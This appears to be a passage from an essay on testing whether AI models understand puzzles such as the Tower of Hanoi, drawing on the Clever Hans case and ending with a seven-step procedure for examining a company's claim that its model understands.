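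The same reasoning applies to the Hanoi results. Few people could write out 255 moves without a mistake, and we wouldn't conclude from a slip at move 40 that someone didn't understand the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues would have a stronger case if they had tested people with the same instructions and ways to keep track of the disks. Leela's forgotten puzzles are another example of performance not showing knowledge, since the network finds the winning move in its middle layers but plays a different one.

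Blaming a failure on an obstacle in the test is useful only if it lets us predict what will happen once the obstacle is removed. Von Osten could have said that blinders upset his horse, but Hans did well in blinders when he could see the questioner. If long answers were the obstacle in the puzzles, models should have been able to write a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, and they could. But the length of the answer doesn't explain why they failed a river crossing that takes only 11 moves.

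Tests made for people and animals don't always work for AI systems. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), the abstract of a talk, recommends borrowing methods from research on infants, animals and patients with brain injuries. It also suggests that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence. If that's right, a model that passes a hard question may still fail easy ones, so examiners need to ask both.

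### Assessing a claim of understanding

Suppose a company announces that its new model understands the Tower of Hanoi. An examiner could proceed as follows.

1. Ask exactly which system the claim covers, including any tools and memory software, and whether "understands" refers to an ability or to an inner model.
2. List the easiest ways to get right answers without understanding. Here they include reciting a familiar solution, copying a textbook program and picking up hints from the examiner.
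3. Choose tests on which those methods would probably fail, such as short puzzles with changed rules, and write down in advance what each explanation predicts.
4. Have people solve every puzzle under the same conditions, to catch impossible ones and to see how often people slip. Whoever marks the answers shouldn't know which came from the model.
5. After a failure, remove one possible obstacle and test again. After a success, take away one aid at a time to see which part of the system the result depends on.
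6. Work out the odds with both a generous and a harsh guess about how often a shortcut would pass. If the harsh guess leaves them near even, look for a different test, since repeating the same one won't help much.
7. If two explanations still predict the same answers to every question anyone can think of, examine the system's inner activity. An examiner who thinks that understanding is purely an ability can skip this step, unless she needs to know how the model will behave on puzzles she hasn't tried.
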